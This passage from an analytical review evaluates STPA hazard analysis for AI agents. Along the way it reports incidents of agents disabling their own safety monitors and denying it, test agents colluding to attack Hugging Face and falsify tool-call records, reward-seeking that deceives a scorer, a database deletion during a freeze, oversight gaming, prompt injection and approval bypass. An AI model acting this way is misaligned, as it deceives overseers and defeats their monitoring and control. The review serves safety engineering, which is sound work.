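The study that Doshi and colleagues published in January 2026 is the most relevant of these to people who deploy agents. Their calendar agent is deliberately simple, with three tools that list events, change an event and send an email. The user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a meeting with a colleague called Bob, and the user agrees to move the meeting. The agent then sends an email that reveals the reason for the appointment. This happens without an attacker or a tool malfunction.

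Doshi and colleagues start their version of STPA with the people affected and what those people value. A leak of private information is a loss because the user values privacy, and a late update is a loss because the other people at the meeting value prompt notice. From these losses they derive two requirements. Emails about a change may contain only essential details, such as the time and place, and nothing private unless the user has authorised it. The agent must also promptly tell everyone else at the event about any change. The second requirement matters because an agent that never sent an email would meet the first.

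Software cannot enforce either requirement as it stands, because someone has to decide what counts as private or prompt. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn each into a rule about tool calls:

- **Data flow:** The details of an event are private from anyone who is not attending it. Anything that the agent derives from private information is at least as private. No email may contain information that is private from its recipient.
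- **Tool order:** Whenever the agent changes an event, its next step must be to send one email to each person attending.

Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so under the first rule no email to Bob could mention it. Doshi and colleagues prefer this to having a second language model check each email, because that model might fail to detect that a title is sensitive or block a harmless message.

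Separate software would check every tool call before it runs. It would block some calls, require others, allow safe ones, and refer unclear ones to the user. To apply the rules, the software must be able to identify private information. Doshi and colleagues propose labeling every tool with what it can do, how confidential its data is, and whether its output is trustworthy. They would build these labels into the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, which currently has only a few optional labels.

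Rules like these can conflict. One cautious option in the paper is to block all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent presumably has to list the events to find a clash, so this would also block the notice that the second rule requires. Doshi and colleagues suggest a better option, hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email.

They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a set size, for one that breaks a given condition. It quickly found sequences in which private information ended up in an outside email when there were no rules, but found none once the rules and confirmation steps were added. It still found harmless sequences in which the agent moved an event and emailed the participants, so the rules did not prevent leaks by blocking every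 action.

Within the size limit, the rules stop every leak that Doshi and colleagues defined in their model, but a longer sequence could still contain one. The result also assumes that the labels are right. If someone labelled the medical appointment as public, the software would let it through. The check does not show that a real agent would behave like the model, and Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the software that would intercept the agent's tool calls.

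This kind of check also cannot reveal a missing requirement. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent might move an important meeting or delete a critical event, but neither of their two requirements covers this. An agent could cancel the wrong meeting, promptly notify everyone, and still meet both requirements.

The study makes a good case for turning requirements into rules outside the model, but it is weaker evidence that STPA finds hazards. Doshi and colleagues go from losses to the behaviour that could cause them, and then to requirements, without presenting a control diagram or going through the four types of unsafe control action. They introduce the leak before they begin the analysis, so the analysis did not discover it. They also restrict the approach to agents with one narrow task, because precise requirements for a general-purpose agent are hard to write. A coding assistant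 with a command line is much closer to a general-purpose agent than to a calendar agent.

### When people lose control of the system

The calendar agent was trying to do what its user wanted. Barrett and colleagues (December 2025) instead examined loss of control, which they understand as the people in charge failing to keep an AI system within its safety constraints. Their main product is a table of prompts for the fourth step of STPA.

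An analyst looks up a command in the table, such as switching the system off, and finds reasons it might fail, each linked to a property of AI. Some of the reasons concern an AI that pursues goals of its own. Others concern the operators, who may be unwilling to switch off a system that the business depends on, or may relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong, even though they have only been lucky. A policymaker could also start from a property such as deception and see which commands it might undermine.

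The paper tries out the prompts on an invented intelligence agency, whose agent reads the chat groups of terrorism suspects and flags possible bomb plots. Human overseers check samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations, and can update the agent or withdraw it. In one plausible scenario, an overseer adds a keyword and the agent becomes less accurate overall. In another, suspects adopt new code words while an update is waiting for approval. In the most worrying scenario, the agent works out which conversations the overseers will sample and behaves well only on those, so the overseers get reassuring feedback about an agent that is missing threats. This suggests requiring that the agent have no information about how the overseers choose their samples.

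The analysis lists only one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area. By that standard, the safest agent would flag every conversation. Barrett and colleagues mention false alarms among the system's goals and in several of their scenarios, but an analyst working from the list of losses could easily forget the innocent people the agent flags. The Vibe Coder analysis included the loss of employees' work for a similar reason.

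Barrett and colleagues report that the prompts were easy to apply and that many of them fitted the example. They wrote both the prompts and the example, so this is not surprising, and many of the scenarios follow the prompts almost word for word. The exercise shows that the prompts can generate scenarios, but not that an analyst without them would have missed any. Barrett and colleagues say they did not compare their approach with others.

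The prompts also cover only human oversight of a system that contains an AI and is already in operation. Barrett and colleagues exclude systems with several agents, systems that modify themselves or their own training, and people who deliberately undermine the controls. GovTech's six-agent fact-checker would be out of scope, as would a coding assistant with a second AI that approves its tool calls. The prompts don't cover alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals in the first place. They include wrong goals as a possible cause of losing control, but not a way to correct them.

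Barrett and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an AI system and found that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026) works through a single hazard to illustrate the method. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. This is reasonable but hard to check, because operators would have to know what the model can do, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a model may hide some of its abilities during tests.

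### From desk exercises to agents in use

In most of these studies, the people who proposed a method also chose the system, did the analysis and judged the result. This is normal for early work, but it provides little evidence of how well a company's own engineers would do with a deadline and a less convenient system. The medical cases in PHASE are closer to practice because the analysts could question people developing the systems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) covers existing software and links each of its 29 principles to a specific point in the released code, but that software is itself a tool for doing STPA.

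None of the studies measures how much harm the analysis prevented. Of the 22 unsafe control actions in the image generator's training data, 20 might never happen, or the list might omit the one that causes the first serious incident. An analyst can raise the count by splitting one problem into several, and even experts who find every entry plausible cannot tell from the list what is missing.

A company that uses STPA on an agent could collect better evidence with fairly little effort. It could save the list of unsafe control actions before deployment, then check after every incident or near miss whether the list included what happened and whether the company had implemented the matching requirement. Serious incidents are rare, but near misses, such as a deletion that an approver stops just in time, should be more common. Rismani and colleagues recommended in 2023 that teams update both kinds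 of analysis after near misses and unexpected failures. Keeping the original version as well would show how many of those failures the analysts had foreseen.

Doshi and colleagues plan a similar test of their own process. They intend to apply it to a wider range of real tools and measure how many risky interactions it covers, how often it interrupts users to ask for confirmation, and how much less useful the rules make an agent.

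## Do unsafe control actions match the ways agents fail?

Until companies record what their analysts predicted and what then happened, the best available check on STPA is to compare it with documented failures. Researchers and security teams have published several lists of the ways agents fail, and investigators have described a few incidents in detail. If unsafe control actions are a good way to think about agents, an analyst should be able to write each of these failures as one. Different failures should also get different entries, because an entry that covers everything doesn't help anyone choose a safeguard. Finally, an analyst should have been able to write the entry before the incident. This last test matters most to a company about to deploy an agent, and it is the hardest to apply fairly when the outcome is already known.

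### Four lists of failures

In April 2025, Bryan, Severi and colleagues on Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. It lists 27 failure modes. Ten are new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another. The other 17 also affect simpler AI systems but become more serious when the system can act. The team interviewed outside developers, attacked existing systems and reviewed their code. It calls this exercise a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), so the list also shows what FMEA produces when specialists use it.

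*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a shorter list from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. It presents ten risks and includes a real incident or a demonstrated attack for most of them.

MAST, a taxonomy from the University of California, Berkeley, classifies failures of agents that work in teams, and none of these failures requires an attacker. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes MAST's three groups as faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses MAST to classify failures in its own agent runs and puts ignoring the task's instructions at 11.8%, wrong verification at 9.1%, failing to ask for clarification at 6.8%, and stopping early at 6.2%.

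In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) take the "dirty dozen" causes of human error used by safety specialists and look for the counterpart of each in an agent. Fatigue becomes a task that needs more context than the model can process, and pressure becomes a preference for speed over accuracy. They argue that companies should treat agents as safety engineers treat people, accepting that they will make mistakes and designing their surroundings accordingly. This approach is similar to STPA's, although most of their entries are causes of error rather than actions.

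### Twelve failures in STPA's terms

The table below restates twelve failures, ten of them from these lists. Acting too early comes from *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), which found it to be one of four recurring problems in 900 records of agents at work. For example, an agent might guess how a database is laid out without inspecting it. The false identity comes from Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), a revision of the 2025 list. The last column is based on where Barrett and colleagues look for causes: a controller's decision rules, its process model, the process it controls, and the channels that carry commands and feedback.

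| Failure | Written as an unsafe control action | Type | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The agent emails customer records to someone with no right to see them | Given | Feedback: a web page contains text that the agent takes for an instruction |
| Wrong tool | The agent calls "deliver pizza" when that tool fires a cannon | Given | Process model: the agent believes the tool's label |
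| Exceeded authority | The agent changes an account that its task does not cover | Given | Command channel: the login opens more than the task needs |
| Forgotten safety instruction | The agent demolishes a green building that is an orphanage | Given | Decision rules: the ban on orphanages has dropped out of focus |
| False identity | A coordinating agent gives permissions to an agent with no right to them | Given | Feedback: the only evidence is the other agent's own claim |
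| Approval out of habit | A person approves a command that will delete live data | Given | Decision rules: after many harmless requests, the person no longer reads them |
| False report of success | The user releases an app when three of its five steps are unfinished | Given | Feedback: the agent reported all five as done |
| Skipped check | The reviewing agent does not test a result before others rely on it | Not given | Decision rules: nothing requires the test |
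| Failure to ask | The agent does not ask which of two customers the user means | Not given | Decision rules: the agent prefers a plausible guess |
| Acting before looking | The agent changes a table before reading how it is laid out | Wrong order | Process model: the agent has guessed the layout |
| Premature stop | The agent stops converting files when half are done | Stopped too soon | Process model: the agent believes it has finished |
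| Endless loop | The agent keeps restarting a failed job until the computing budget is gone | Continued too long | Feedback: nothing reports the spending |

The pizza cannon and the orphanage are illustrations from Bellay and colleagues, but the forgotten instruction resembles a failure that OpenAI reports in its own models. It says they were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that it trained a later model specifically to remember them.

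All twelve failures fit the definition of an unsafe control action, but in two rows a person gives the unsafe command. A false report of success is feedback, so it does harm only when someone acts on it. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that carries out the first and last steps of a five-step task and reports all five as complete. An analyst who listed only the agent's commands would miss this failure, which is one reason to include separate rows for the user and the approver.

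Some of the entries Bryan and colleagues list are conditions, such as "incorrect permissions" and "insufficient isolation". An analyst can turn these into commands by moving up the diagram. For example, the deploying team gives the agent a login to the live database when its task needs only the test one. "Organisational knowledge loss" is harder to turn into a command. Managers might keep assigning a job to the agent until none of their staff can do it, which is a command that continues too long.

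So the scheme can express almost everything on the lists. This gives the scheme only limited support, because Leveson and Thomas designed the four types to cover every possible command, and an invented failure would fit them just as well.

### Why most entries are commands that the controller gave

Seven of the twelve failures fall under "given". That total could change with a different dozen, or if someone treated the endless loop as a series of separate restarts, each given when it should not have been. But the security lists are weighted heavily toward this category, because an attacker usually wants the agent to do something. In its commentary on the OWASP list, Microsoft describes agentic failures as bad outcomes and rarely "bad output".

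Everyday failures in agent teams look different. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs. Agents kept a wrong view of the problem after a correction in 62.1% of them and agreed too early in 59.6%. In about a third, they settled on an answer that nobody had verified. The paper concludes that first mistakes matter less than failures to repair, verify and agree. In STPA's terms, most of these failures are control actions that agents didn't give or gave too early.

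All 3,211 runs had failed, so the percentages don't measure how often successful teams behave the same way. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compared successful and failed runs and found that verification failures strongly predicted failure.

An owner can therefore cover most of the security lists without STPA by asking "What harmful things could this agent do?" The other three types are more useful for agents that check or correct one another, where the harmful event is often a reviewer's failure to object.

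The location of the cause is more informative than the type. In seven of the twelve rows, the controller acted on false or missing information because its feedback was bad or its process model was wrong. Better feedback could prevent many of these failures without any change to the model.

### Different failures under one entry

STPA is less good at distinguishing failures. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the Replit deletion under "rogue agents", alongside misalignment and concealment. The PocketOS deletion would presumably go under their heading for abuse of identity and privilege, because the assistant used a key it had found. In STPA both are the same unsafe control action, deleting data while connected to a live database, and they differ only in their loss scenarios.

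Prompt injection is a single item on a security list, but in STPA it is a possible cause of almost every command listed under "given". A company with forty agents would have to check forty analyses to find out how exposed they are to it. GovTech's register, by Khoo and colleagues, handles this better because it gives each known attack its own row.

Sorting failures by unsafe control action suits an engineer building a permission gate, who needs to know which commands to stop and in which context, whatever prompted them. A tester planning attacks needs to know the mechanisms that cause the failures, so sorting by mechanism suits that work better.

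Published taxonomies don't separate failures perfectly either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tried to match three failures to entries in the MAST taxonomy, all from teams of agents that estimate probabilities. Two matched well. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, later agents did not check whether earlier ones had supplied real evidence. The third, in which the agents drifted towards a middle value, did not match any single entry cleanly.

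STPA has an advantage when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that keep private information for separate clients. Some MAST failures, such as resetting a shared conversation, disappear there. Others reverse. Withholding information harms a team with one goal, but an agent negotiating a price should not reveal its client's limit. A fixed list has to be revised to cover this. An STPA analyst who has named the clients and their losses would find both kinds of failure with the usual questions, because each unsafe control action is already defined by its context.

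### The Replit deletion

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide to the OWASP list by the security company Cycode, counts Replit's July 2025 deletion of data during a freeze on all changes among the real incidents behind the list. The matching unsafe control action is "the agent deletes data during a freeze". An analyst who had included the freeze and the live database in the diagram would probably have written this early on.

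The deletion went through, so the freeze evidently did not remove the agent's write access. No control made the database refuse changes during the freeze, so the freeze worked only if the agent obeyed it.

Developers using STPA would foresee an agent deleting a live database, but so would developers using most other methods, or none. The OWASP label "rogue agents" suggests that the agent's motives are the problem, whereas the STPA requirement would work whether the agent was rogue or confused.

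### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had interfered with its safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on October 3 an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a chat program's history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. The second agent was moving a program to a new setup. It removed the program's monitor to match a reference version, then denied this to the user. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and decided that routine instructions allowed weakening them.

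The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

These cases show the different types of unsafe control action. The agent gave a harmful command when it switched off the alerts, and it omitted a needed one when it launched software without turning on its monitoring. The instruction about chat messages stayed in force after the search it was meant for, like the Vibe Coder's approvals that outlast their task. The false denial gave the user incorrect feedback.

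A control diagram normally shows monitoring as an arrow from the agent up to the people in charge. Here the agent could change the monitoring itself, because the monitoring code was part of its job. The system lacked a control, enforced outside the agent, that allowed only the security team to alter monitoring. It also lacked feedback to show when a monitor had stopped working. This feedback was needed because a disabled monitor sends no alerts, and neither does a working one when the agent behaves well.

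An analyst might have found this beforehand, depending on how they drew the monitor. If it was just an arrow, the table of commands had no place for "the agent switches off the monitor". Drawing it as a box with settings that someone can change would have led almost automatically to that entry. Barrett and colleagues came close ten months earlier with a hypothetical surveillance agent that works out which conversations its overseers will check, but it deceives them without touching their equipment.

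According to ABC News, OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour and has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. In STPA, these are two loss scenarios for the same unsafe command. Locking the monitor's settings addresses both, so OpenAI can act before it knows which explanation is right, though it would still need to find out to know what else these agents might do.

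### Agents that found one another

The largest incident began as a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can exploit weaknesses in software, on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (METR, an independent evaluator, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days.)

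Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They believed that the scorer read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents based much of their effort on a false process model.

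The agents met through a shared store of software packages. METR understands that the store was not designed to hide one user's activity from another, so the agents' isolation was an assumption that no control enforced. OpenAI's feedback was also less reliable. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, agents had falsified the recorded results of tool calls, though METR saw this only on a small scale.

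A typical control diagram of the test would have had the staff at the top, one box for "agent" below them, and the agent's tools at the bottom. Leveson and Thomas recommend this kind of abstraction, but using one box for thousands of identical agents would have hidden the problem, because a diagram with only one agent cannot show a link between agents. Drawing two agents would have been enough, because both would have had an arrow to the same package store, and the analyst could then have asked whether either agent could see anything the other did there.

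This is easy to say in hindsight. A checklist could have prompted the same question at least as directly, since Bryan and colleagues had listed "insufficient isolation" fifteen months earlier.

### Links that appear after the analysis

The message board, the PocketOS token and the disabled monitors all expose a weakness in any fixed control diagram. The analyst draws the connections that the designers intended or know about, but a capable agent can find others while it works.

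At OpenAI, the agents formed a hierarchy. METR describes one agent that coordinated much of the cheating and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly chosen runs included work that traced back to this agent. For several days, some agents took their instructions mainly from other agents, although the staff's diagram would have had no arrow from one agent to another.

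STPA's best answer is to model possible connections instead of only intended ones. An analyst could list every login, network route and shared service within the agent's reach, and count each as a link unless something blocks it. Microsoft recommends a similar inventory of plugins, tool servers, prompts and tool descriptions for every deployed agent. At PocketOS, a search for stray access keys would have revealed the path to the live database before the assistant used it.

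However, an inventory covers only the links that people can find, and a capable agent may search more thoroughly than they do. When an agent finds a new link, the hazards and constraints remain more useful than the diagram. For example, "It must be possible to restore the live records within a set time" is a sound requirement whichever route the agent takes, provided that the route doesn't also reach the backups. The more inventive the agent, the more a company should rely on such requirements, because they limit the damage without assuming a particular route.

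### Harm from steps that are each safe

Bellay and colleagues use the term "mosaic actions" for harmful tasks made up of steps that each look innocent. The agent may not recognise that the steps add up to something the rules forbid. Microsoft's testers found the same problem in deployed systems. Bypassing human approval was the failure they exploited most consistently in a year of attacks, and one method was a chain of small steps, none of which clearly needed review.

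As with combinations of tools, an STPA analyst can include the earlier steps in the context of the last command, but has to think of the sequence first. Ten tools allow 100,000 sequences of five tool calls, and almost all of them are harmless.

A company does better to monitor the combined effect of an agent's actions. If the hazard is that too many customer records leave the company, a daily limit on outgoing records works for every sequence of actions, including ones nobody imagined. OpenAI uses a monitor that reviews an agent's whole run, not just single actions, for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. Bellay and colleagues suggest that the agent, or a second agent acting as a critic, should consider the combined effect of a plan before it is carried out.

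Microsoft advises splitting a compound action into its parts before asking a person to approve it, and basing the approval summary on the actual tool calls rather than the agent's description. In the Vibe Coder analysis, considering what the approver needs to know led to nearly the same requirement. This gives the method some support, but the example came after Microsoft's findings, so it doesn't count as a prediction.

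### Cheating that spreads

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began. More than 90% quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was outside their task, but they thought the board's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

If agents draw one another into cheating, an STPA analyst would write one entry for it, such as "an agent acts on another agent's request when no person has authorised the request". The entry is correct, but it does not show that each agent that joins may draw in others, and it does not distinguish an agent that cheats alone from one that sets off hundreds of others.

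A likelihood rating would do no better if the assessor treated the agents as independent. If tests had shown that a single agent joins an attack 1% of the time, the assessor would have expected about 5 of the 533 agents to join, but at least 480 did. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the general point that interaction between agents can make existing failures more or less common, sometimes through feedback that amplifies them, and can create new ones. Testing agents one at a time is therefore weak evidence of how a group will behave.

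STPA can at least lead to a safeguard without an estimate of how fast the behaviour spreads. If agents have no reason to communicate, the company can cut the link between them. But many companies want their agents to cooperate, so they need to know how large a group can get before one bad example takes over. They would have to find that out by experiment, because a control diagram doesn't show it.

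### Goals inside the model

The OpenAI agents were trying to get a passing score, even when that meant deceiving the scorer. This is reward-seeking, in which an agent pursues whatever earns a good score instead of what its developers wanted the score to measure. An analyst using STPA can list this tendency among the controller's decision rules, but only if they already know about it, because the method doesn't reveal what a model has learned to pursue.

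Once the analyst suspects reward-seeking, STPA becomes useful again. The scorer is a controller that judges the agents, so they should not have access to its workings or records. The table of unsafe control actions should also include the staff's commands. "The staff assign an impossible task" is unsafe if an agent can only get a good mark by finishing the task, which suggests letting agents report a task as impossible without being marked down. Both requirements seem sensible even for a model that does not seek reward.

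STPA is better suited to containing the effects of an agent's bad goal than to predicting that the agent will have one. Only testing the model or studying its training can show how strongly it tends toward such a goal.

### Harm through advice

An agent can also do harm without using a tool, by persuading someone. Sotiropoulos and colleagues have a separate entry for cases where confident, polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions. Bellay and colleagues give the example of an agent that recommends a medical treatment without mentioning how often it works, which makes the agent seem more authoritative than it is.

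If the doctor decides, the recommendation is feedback and the prescription is the unsafe command. This analysis works well for a single decision and leads to a requirement that software can at least partly check, such as showing the success rate next to every recommendation.

Unsafe control actions are a poor match for influence that builds up over time. One example from Bryan and colleagues is parasocial relationships, in which a user becomes attached to an AI system. No single message is the unsafe one, and the harm might come after months of pleasant conversation. People also disagree about when attachment becomes a loss. An analyst could write "the agent continues the conversation too long", but would then need to specify when the agent should stop, and STPA has no method for choosing that point.

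### STPA-Sec

William Young and Leveson adapted STPA to security as STPA-Sec. Analysts start from the losses an attack could cause and the controls that have to hold, rather than from a list of known attackers and their techniques. They use the same diagram and four types of unsafe control action as STPA, and at each point they ask the handbook's question of whether commands or feedback could be forged or blocked.

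Microsoft's revised list offers a rough check of how many failures an analyst would have predicted by asking how someone could forge each kind of feedback. In June 2026 the red team added seven failure modes after a year of attacks on deployed agents, which had confirmed some of the original predictions, falsified others and revealed failures nobody had anticipated. In six of the seven, an attacker feeds the agent something false or misleading: a poisoned plugin, an instruction disguised as part of the task, a false claim of identity, hidden content on a screen, biased material early in a session, or a doctored tool description. An analyst who had asked that question in April 2025 should have predicted all six in outline.

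The exception is an agent that reveals details of its design, such as the names of its tools or the rules that trigger human approval. An analyst would find this failure only by treating those details as secrets worth protecting.

STPA-Sec identifies the attacks only in outline. Its question about forged feedback can lead an analyst to "someone could put misleading content on the screen", but not to the particular forms that testers need to try, which a specialist's list supplies. The comparison is also biased towards STPA-Sec, because six known attacks are easy to fit under a broad question.

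The message board also shows that analysts should consider insiders as possible attackers. The agents under test falsified some of the transcripts that described their own behaviour. An STPA-Sec analyst would have predicted this only after listing the company's own agents as possible adversaries, which many owners of a coding assistant would still have considered excessive.

### Revision and CAST

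Leveson also developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a companion method for investigating accidents rather than predicting them. The investigator draws the control structure at the time of the accident and asks what each controller was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given what it knew. For the agent that switched off the alerts, the investigator would ask why a repair job included access to alert settings, and who else had assumed that a monitor would stay on.

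Analysts can then add the answers to the next version of the STPA, which is also how advocates of the method would deal with links missing from the first version. By revising it, they can predict a second failure of the same kind. METR relays OpenAI's account that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If the people who ran the July test knew this, a revised diagram would have included links between agents in time. OpenAI also reports that it built tests from failures seen in real use, and that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

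But agents leave little time for revision. On October 6, OpenAI found a second agent that had tampered with its monitoring, three days after the first switched off the alerts.

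## Whether STPA finds more than other methods, and what it costs

Analysts can describe most agent failures in STPA's terms, but they might have found the same failures with a method that takes less work. The obvious test is to have people analyse one system with different methods and compare the results. Researchers have done this for trains, cars and aircraft, whose software can also cause harm without any part breaking.

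### An experiment with students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods, FMEA and fault tree analysis, at the University of Stuttgart. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

The researchers randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system, using a different method for each. The students got two hours of training in a method, then two hours to write safety requirements for the software. Only five had any background in safety analysis, and none knew what the researchers expected to find. The table gives averages over the three systems.

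| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |

The shares in the first column add up to 100%, but they should add up to more if two groups using different methods found the same requirement, because it would count once in the total and towards both methods' shares. Either the groups never wrote the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a train door, or Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted duplicates separately. In that case, the column only shows which method produced the longest lists.

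The second column counts types of requirement, such as those about a missing input or a wrong output, so splitting one requirement into several does not raise the figure. STPA's lead over FMEA is much smaller here, at 70% to 63%, and with only three group reports per method, it could easily be due to chance.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is the most thorough of the three methods but also the slowest. Going by the first column, though, the students found slightly more per minute with STPA than with FMEA. The study had no expert's list to check the results against, so a trivial requirement counted as much as a vital one.

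### A car that brakes by itself

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) used more experienced analysts, but only one per method. They analysed a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Sulaman had already applied STPA to it in an earlier study (Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues, 2014), which rated the effort as "moderate". Beer, who had 20 years' experience in industry, then applied FMEA to the same documents without seeing the STPA results. By their rough estimate, the two analyses took about the same amount of time.

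The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Sulaman and colleagues say that both methods found 13, STPA alone found 9, and FMEA alone found 8. But in their list of matches, two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so 11 of the 22 STPA hazards have no match, rather than 9.

Three of those 11 hazards describe the car braking unnecessarily and differ mainly in which component produces the false signal. Listing them as one hazard would have shortened the list by two without making it less useful.

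Each analyst also missed important problems. Beer's FMEA omitted the false signals that make the car brake for no reason. Sulaman's STPA omitted a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, or the reverse. Beer had scored both failures at 80 out of a possible 125, which put them among the top three in the FMEA's ranking.

The scores were also unreliable. Beer's list included an attacker who impersonates a measuring device, a threat missing from the STPA. It had the highest severity rating but the lowest likelihood, so its score was 15, the lowest of all. Sulaman and colleagues call that score misleading.

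They conclude that the two methods give similar results and complement each other. They also note that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods like FMEA came from people who had helped develop STPA. Research on digital controls in the American nuclear industry similarly concluded that no single method was enough, and engineers there have combined STPA with fault trees. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, however, favors STPA over functional hazard analysis, another method engineers often use for software-heavy systems.

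### Findings that later came true

Lists of hazards are more convincing when some of the hazards later occur. The best example is an STPA of a Rolls-Royce aircraft engine control system, published in 2014 and described in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). The system had already passed the standard safety assessment and two years of flight tests. The analysts still found a subtle failure that could have been catastrophic, plus 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and engineers had to make late changes to the design.

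Manufacturers of other aircraft had developed control systems for the same purpose without STPA. Twice, such a system shut down both engines in the way the earlier STPA had described. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) dates these events to 2016 and 2018. In the second, the aircraft landed but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Mechanics could not find a fault because no component had failed. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the changes that followed matched solutions the STPA had produced years before.

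To evaluate STPA for themselves, about 20 experts from aviation authorities and NASA learned the method and applied it to real systems that regulators had already approved. A separate team collected records of incidents involving those systems, which the experts saw only after their analysis. The experts found that if a pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions, both engines would shut down, even though the three systems involved were all working properly.

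The incidents make this stronger evidence than a count of hazards, and the engine shutdowns are too specific for the match to be a coincidence. But Thomas helped develop STPA, and Van Houdt was a sponsor of the project. Thomas had also presented the engine events at a workshop in 2023, so the organisers may have known what there was to find even if the experts did not. The comparison also favours whoever looks second, since a fresh team using FMEA might have found some of the same flaws in a system others had already approved. Judging how well STPA predicts accidents would also require counting the findings that never came true and the incidents the analysts missed.

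Most of the evaluation's other results are survey answers. Of the respondents (about 16, judging by the percentages), 87% said STPA should be part of safety assessment and nobody said it should not. When asked whether STPA would catch the problems of Boeing's 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, 69% said yes, 6% said no and the rest did not answer. Everyone knew by then what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX, so this result only measures confidence in STPA.

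### Whether two teams would agree

A company that commissions an STPA would like to know whether another team would have found the same hazards. Assessors using risk matrices often rate the same hazard differently. STPA analysts don't have to agree on a likelihood, which should make their results more consistent, but they could still differ on other choices, such as where to draw the system boundary.

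The two comparisons with FMEA don't show whether different people using STPA on the same system would get similar results. In Stuttgart, each of the three groups used STPA on a different system, and in the collision-avoidance study only one person used it. Thomas and Van Houdt write that practitioners with standard training consistently found the flaws in the Rolls-Royce system, but they give no counts. Even if every practitioner found the most serious flaw, the rest of their lists could have been very different.

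A better test would be to give several teams the same description of an agent and count how many findings appear on more than one list. The overlap would give a rough idea of how much all the teams had missed. If most findings appeared on only one list, another team would probably find many new ones.

### Time, training and expert help

An STPA can take anywhere from hours to months. The students spent about two hours on each small controller, and each analysis of the text-to-image generator took 10 to 12 hours. Kim, in slides on STPA for subsea equipment, relays a larger case in which two people spent three months analysing the US missile defence system. They found so many flaws that engineers needed another six months to fix them before deployment. The analysis was a small part of the total work in that case, and whoever paid for it would presumably have wanted to know about the flaws anyway.

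Money spent on STPA can also be wasted. Thomas and Young (2026, *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*) audited a government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without producing what its sponsors expected. They checked the work against 70 items from an industry standard for STPA. The team had mostly addressed 1 item, partly addressed 10, and not addressed 57 at all. The other 2 did not apply. The engineers were talented and used STPA's vocabulary, but they had skipped most of the required activities.

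Thomas and Young attribute this to the lack of formal training, an experienced facilitator, and a plan for reviewing the work. They contrast it with a US Air Force team that had training and a facilitator, and applied STPA in about one to two weeks before test flights of an aircraft flown by AI.

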